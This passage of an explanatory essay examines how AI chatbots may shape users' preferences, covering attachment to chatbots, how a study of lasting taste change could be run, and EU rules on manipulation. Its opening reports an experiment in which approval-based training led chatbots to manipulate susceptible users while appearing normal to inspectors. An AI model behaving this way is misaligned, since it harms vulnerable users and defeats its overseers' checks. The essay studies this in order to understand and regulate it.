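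Such a pattern would be hard to catch in an ordinary inspection. If one user in fifty is susceptible, an inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Even if the inspector found one, the chatbot's average behaviour would still look good. The experiment didn't use real users, so it shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it.

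Companies also train separate models to predict which replies people will prefer, and use those predictions to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher rating to the reply with more potential for distortion, so replacing users' ratings with such a model wouldn't reliably solve the problem.

### Preferences formed within a relationship

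Most of the persuasion experiments involved a single conversation between strangers, but some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2025 that a person's preferences in such a relationship develop partly through her exchanges with the AI. A system that tries to give her what she wants is then serving preferences it helped form.

A spouse also influences a person's preferences, but that influence is somewhat limited because a spouse can get bored, disagree, or want an evening alone. A company can design a chatbot that is always available and agreeable, and may earn more the longer people talk to it.

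Sharma and colleagues found about 4,150 conversations with signs of moderate or severe attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and often as a romantic partner. Some kept files recording anniversaries and shared memories so that they could continue the relationship in a new conversation. Others said that nobody else understood them. Signs that distortion had occurred were more common where attachment was stronger. This correlation doesn't show that attachment causes distortion, since a crisis might make someone both more attached and more likely to act on bad advice.

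As with Elsa's cult, the relationship may have produced the person's approval of it, so how her life is going may be a better guide than her approval. But judging the relationship by how her life is going still requires asking how it would go without the chatbot. About a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance on Claude came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. For someone with nobody else to talk to, the chatbot may be much better than having no one, even if it is worse than a good friend.

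### What a study of lasting preference change would need

Suppose Finley had learned about jazz from a chatbot instead of a feed, and researchers wanted to know whether chatbots can give people a lasting taste for music. They could recruit people with no particular attitude to jazz and assign them at random to three groups. For three months, one group would talk to a chatbot that promotes jazz, another would talk to a chatbot that discusses whatever music the user brings up, and the third would have no chatbot. Comparing the first two groups would show what the promotion added, and comparing the last two would show the effect of having a chatbot at all.

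The researchers would record people's preferences before the first conversation. Participants would give ratings, and could also choose between unlabelled recordings or decide whether to spend a voucher on a jazz concert or a film. A year after access to the chatbots ended, the researchers would repeat the questions and choices without mentioning the conversations.

The researchers would also need to separate tastes from beliefs. If the chatbot had told people that jazz improves memory, some might listen for that reason. The researchers could tell everyone that there is no good evidence for this and see who keeps listening. Those who stopped would have had a derived preference, and those who continued would be more likely to like the music for its own sake.

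Such a study would have to be very large if changes in taste fade as much as the changes in opinion did. The effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size months later. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting the later effect as reliably as the first would take about 46 times as many people. Three months of conversation might have a larger lasting effect than 14 minutes, but nobody has shown that it does.

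To learn whether the change was good or bad for participants, the researchers would have to measure more than participants' taste in music. They could ask participants at the start whether they would welcome such a change, ask again a year later after explaining what the chatbot had tried to do, and track their sleep, spending and friendships throughout. These measures might conflict, and the researchers would then have to decide which to use in judging harm.

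Jazz is harmless enough for an experiment like this, but researchers couldn't ethically assign lonely people to a chatbot that encourages dependence. They could instead ask people who already use such a chatbot to try a version that never says it would miss them. If those people stayed just as attached, that wouldn't prove the remark had never mattered, because it might have contributed to their attachment months earlier.

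## How the law draws the line

Legislators have to decide which influences to forbid while philosophers still disagree about which preferences are authentic. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. To apply the ban, an authority compares the decision a person made with the one they would have made without the manipulation, then asks whether the difference is likely to cause serious harm. The authority doesn't have to decide what anyone ought to want.

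### The elements of the ban

The ban covers companies that sell an AI system as well as those that use one. It applies only if all of these are true:

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. they have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken;
3. they do this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
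4. the decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain them at length, with examples, but aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

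The European Commission's first draft of the Act covered only subliminal techniques, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses a deceptive technique, while a system that plays background sounds to make people anxious may use a manipulative one. The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system may learn it in training, so regulators don't have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything. If the manipulation is only incidental, the ban doesn't apply to a provider that took suitable precautions.

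Because of the words "objective or effect", the ban applies even if a company didn't intend the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack.

An authority needs a baseline before it can find that behaviour was distorted. The Commission uses the decision the person would normally have made without the technique. This is much easier to imagine than the decision she would have made without any influences, because it removes only one influence and keeps everything else that formed her preferences, including her upbringing and the advertisements she saw last year.

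According to the Commission, a person must understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may be affecting her to make an informed decision. The impairment of her ability to make such a decision has to be substantial.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. A technique that meets the first element still falls outside the ban if it does not cause significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban does not cover it because the benefit to users' health outweighs the discomfort they suffer. Someone who thinks that manipulation is wrong even when it helps people will find this too permissive. Other laws may still forbid the chatbot, and EU consumer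 law does not require significant harm.

The elements draw on different tests:

| Element | What an authority looks for | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive methods | Means |
| Objective or effect | An aim of distorting behaviour, or that result | Means for the aim, a comparison with the baseline for the result |
| Distorted behaviour | A decision she would not otherwise have taken | A comparison with the baseline |
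| Impaired ability to decide | A substantial loss of understanding or free choice | Means, and partly endorsement, since it matters what she would choose if informed |
| Significant harm | Serious damage to health, finances or similar interests | Welfare |

Because all of its elements must be met, the ban mostly covers cases that count as harmful under several tests. That is a sensible way to legislate when no single test is reliable, but it leaves out many cases that count as harmful under only one. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

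### Where lawful persuasion begins

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but has to be open about what the system is for and give accurate information. Its example of persuasion is a system that makes recommendations using a transparent algorithm and the user's preferences and controls, while its example of manipulation is a system that steers users with images they can't consciously see.

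Another pair of examples involves software that reads customers' emotions. The Commission calls it persuasion if customers know about the software and the company uses it to give them better support, but manipulation if the company secretly uses it to find the moment when someone is most likely to buy and then offers her a higher price.

The second pair also differs in whether the customers gain or lose, which adds a criterion. The Commission writes that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Who benefits is a poor guide by itself, because an honest salesman may profit from a sale the buyer regrets, and the elders who shielded a child from strong objections thought they were doing her good.

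Consent can also make a difference. The Commission would allow a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques if users knew about them and freely agreed. Because users agree before the influence begins, it can't have produced their approval. The Commission's position resembles Christman's view that people can autonomously choose to have their desires formed in unusual ways.

### The average consumer

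The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, long before the AI Act, forbids traders to mislead or pressure people into "transactional decisions", such as purchases, that they would not otherwise have made. Courts use the likely reaction of an average consumer as the baseline. This consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors.

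Suppose an advertisement promises that a face cream will make anyone look like a film star. A few people may believe it, but a court would probably decide that the average consumer wouldn't. The average-consumer test isn't statistical, so the court needn't survey anyone.

The "average consumer" standard is a compromise between protecting consumers and letting businesses trade freely. It does not come from studying what people are like without influence, and legislators who cared more about protection could have chosen a more gullible consumer as the standard. Courts have also come to treat the average consumer as a little less rational. In Compass Banca (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

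The European Commission borrows the standard for the AI Act, under which authorities would usually consider an average member of the group a system affects. This could miss systems like the ones Marcus Williams and others trained, which manipulated susceptible users and behaved normally with everyone else. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

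The standard specifies how carefully the average consumer thinks, but not what she wants. That is enough to judge a false price or a hidden fee, since almost everyone would rather not overpay, but it doesn't help decide whether someone should have come to want the face cream.

### Deceptive interfaces and feeds without profiling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, including social media, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. People often call such designs dark patterns. An example is a website that lets someone subscribe with one click but makes them search through six menus to cancel.

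The Commission describes the ban as protecting people from actions that may not match their "genuine intentions". In the usual cases, identifying those intentions requires very little theory, even though the phrase sounds like an appeal to authentic preferences. For example, someone looking for the cancel button wants to cancel, and the company knows it.

Article 38 of the same law requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a user's interests or behaviour. The law relies on endorsement, since it leaves the choice to the user and doesn't treat the personalised feed as harmful or the alternative as neutral. The alternative could be chronological or rank posts by general popularity, and the field experiments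 showed that a feed without personalisation still influences people.

### Changing what people want without changing what they do

All these rules concern behaviour or decisions. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that this leaves a gap. A system might change someone's preferences now and her behaviour only much later, so nothing she does at the time would attract a regulator's attention. They also argued that even a legislator who cares only about behaviour should care about preferences, because preferences and behaviour affect each other.

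Some commentators on the Parliament's June 2023 draft of the EU AI Act proposed that the Act should expressly prohibit AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences, but the final text still refers only to behaviour.

The European Commission has since narrowed the gap in its guidelines. There, impaired decision-making includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and subliminal techniques include those that affect how people form values. Harm also doesn't have to follow quickly. If a girl learned from an app to prize thinness and began starving herself three years later, the delay alone wouldn't put the app outside the ban, though it would make the cause much harder to prove.

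A different gap remains even when behaviour changes at once. Suppose an app gives a man a craving for status, and he spends his savings on a watch. He compares prices, reads the reviews and knows what he is giving up. His ability to make an informed decision may be as good as ever, because the app changed what he wants, not how well he pursues it. The Commission refers to "autonomous" decisions as well as informed ones, but doesn't explain when a want is autonomous.

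However, there are good reasons to hesitate before legislating on preferences. A regulator can check whether someone bought a watch, but what that person prefers may depend on how the regulator asks. "Distort" also implies an undistorted preference to compare with, and Franklin and colleagues don't say how to find it. A maths tutor designed to make pupils love maths changes their preferences purposefully and materially, so whether the law would apply depends on whether the change counts as a distortion. A government that could decide what counts as a distortion would also have power over political and religious values, in which it has its own interest.

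Some of these objections would be weaker if legislators kept the other elements and only replaced "behaviour" with "behaviour or preferences". The maths tutor would remain legal, because it uses no forbidden technique and does no significant harm. An app that used subliminal images to make someone loathe her own body could be banned, even if she never acted on the feeling. This seems better than a ban on distorting preferences as such. The problem of proof would remain, and legislators would need to rewrite the element of an informed decision, since she may not have made any decision.

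In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated by governments or companies. He recognises that a general legal right could be vague and cover too much, so he favours beginning with particular practices, such as tricks that cost people money. In those cases, the victim has lost something she already wanted to keep. A right of this kind would protect how people choose, so a court could enforce it without ranking their preferences. But it would do little for the man with the watch unless the app's methods were manipulative, and courts would have to decide what counts as manipulative.

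### Enforcement and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

National authorities enforce the AI Act's ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 amendment also gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The European Commission has begun to use the Digital Services Act to challenge features that keep people watching. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram might break the law.

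On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A trick that keeps someone on an app for another hour could then be unfair even if they buy nothing.

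Adults would also be able to switch off features that encourage excessive use. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists autoplay, unprompted notifications, streaks and simulated relationships among them. Simulated relationships could include a chatbot telling a lonely user it would miss her.

Critics object that these features would be on unless the user turned them off. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, says that these apps are designed to undermine the choice the Commission relies on. Her group wants non-personalised recommendations to be the default, and addictive features to start only with explicit consent. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly complains that the proposal leaves too much to users.

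Neither default is neutral. If the feature is off by default, a user can decide whether she wants it before it has had a chance to change her, whereas if it is on by default, she may already have the habit when she decides whether to turn it off. This is a good argument for the critics' version, at least for new users. Someone who has used the app for years would already have the habit under either default.

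The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, and Domínguez de Olazábal notes that this figure includes the value of lost time. To count an hour on an app as lost, someone has to decide that the user didn't really want it or would have been better off without it. The estimate therefore relies on a judgement about preferences or welfare, which the proposed rules mostly avoid.

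In early December 2026, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If the Parliament and the member states agree to it, it would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### Jazz under EU law

None of these laws applies to Daniel, who learned to love jazz from a friend and a lot of concerts. They also don't cover most of what happened to Elsa, because her cult used drugs and people. Criminal law would be more relevant there. Suppose the cult had instead used a chatbot with subliminal messages. If she came to love jazz and nothing else changed, the AI Act's ban would probably not apply, because nothing suggests significant harm. The ban probably would apply if the messages also led her to give the cult her savings.

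Finley's love of jazz would be very hard to challenge. One of the European Commission's examples is a music platform that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers this unlikely to cause significant harm, since people are only listening to music.

The habit of watching until three in the morning is a better candidate, because the Commission counts insomnia among the harms that addictive design can cause. On a very large platform, Finley can already choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Digital Fairness Act would also let Finley turn off autoplay, but videos would keep playing automatically until Finley did.
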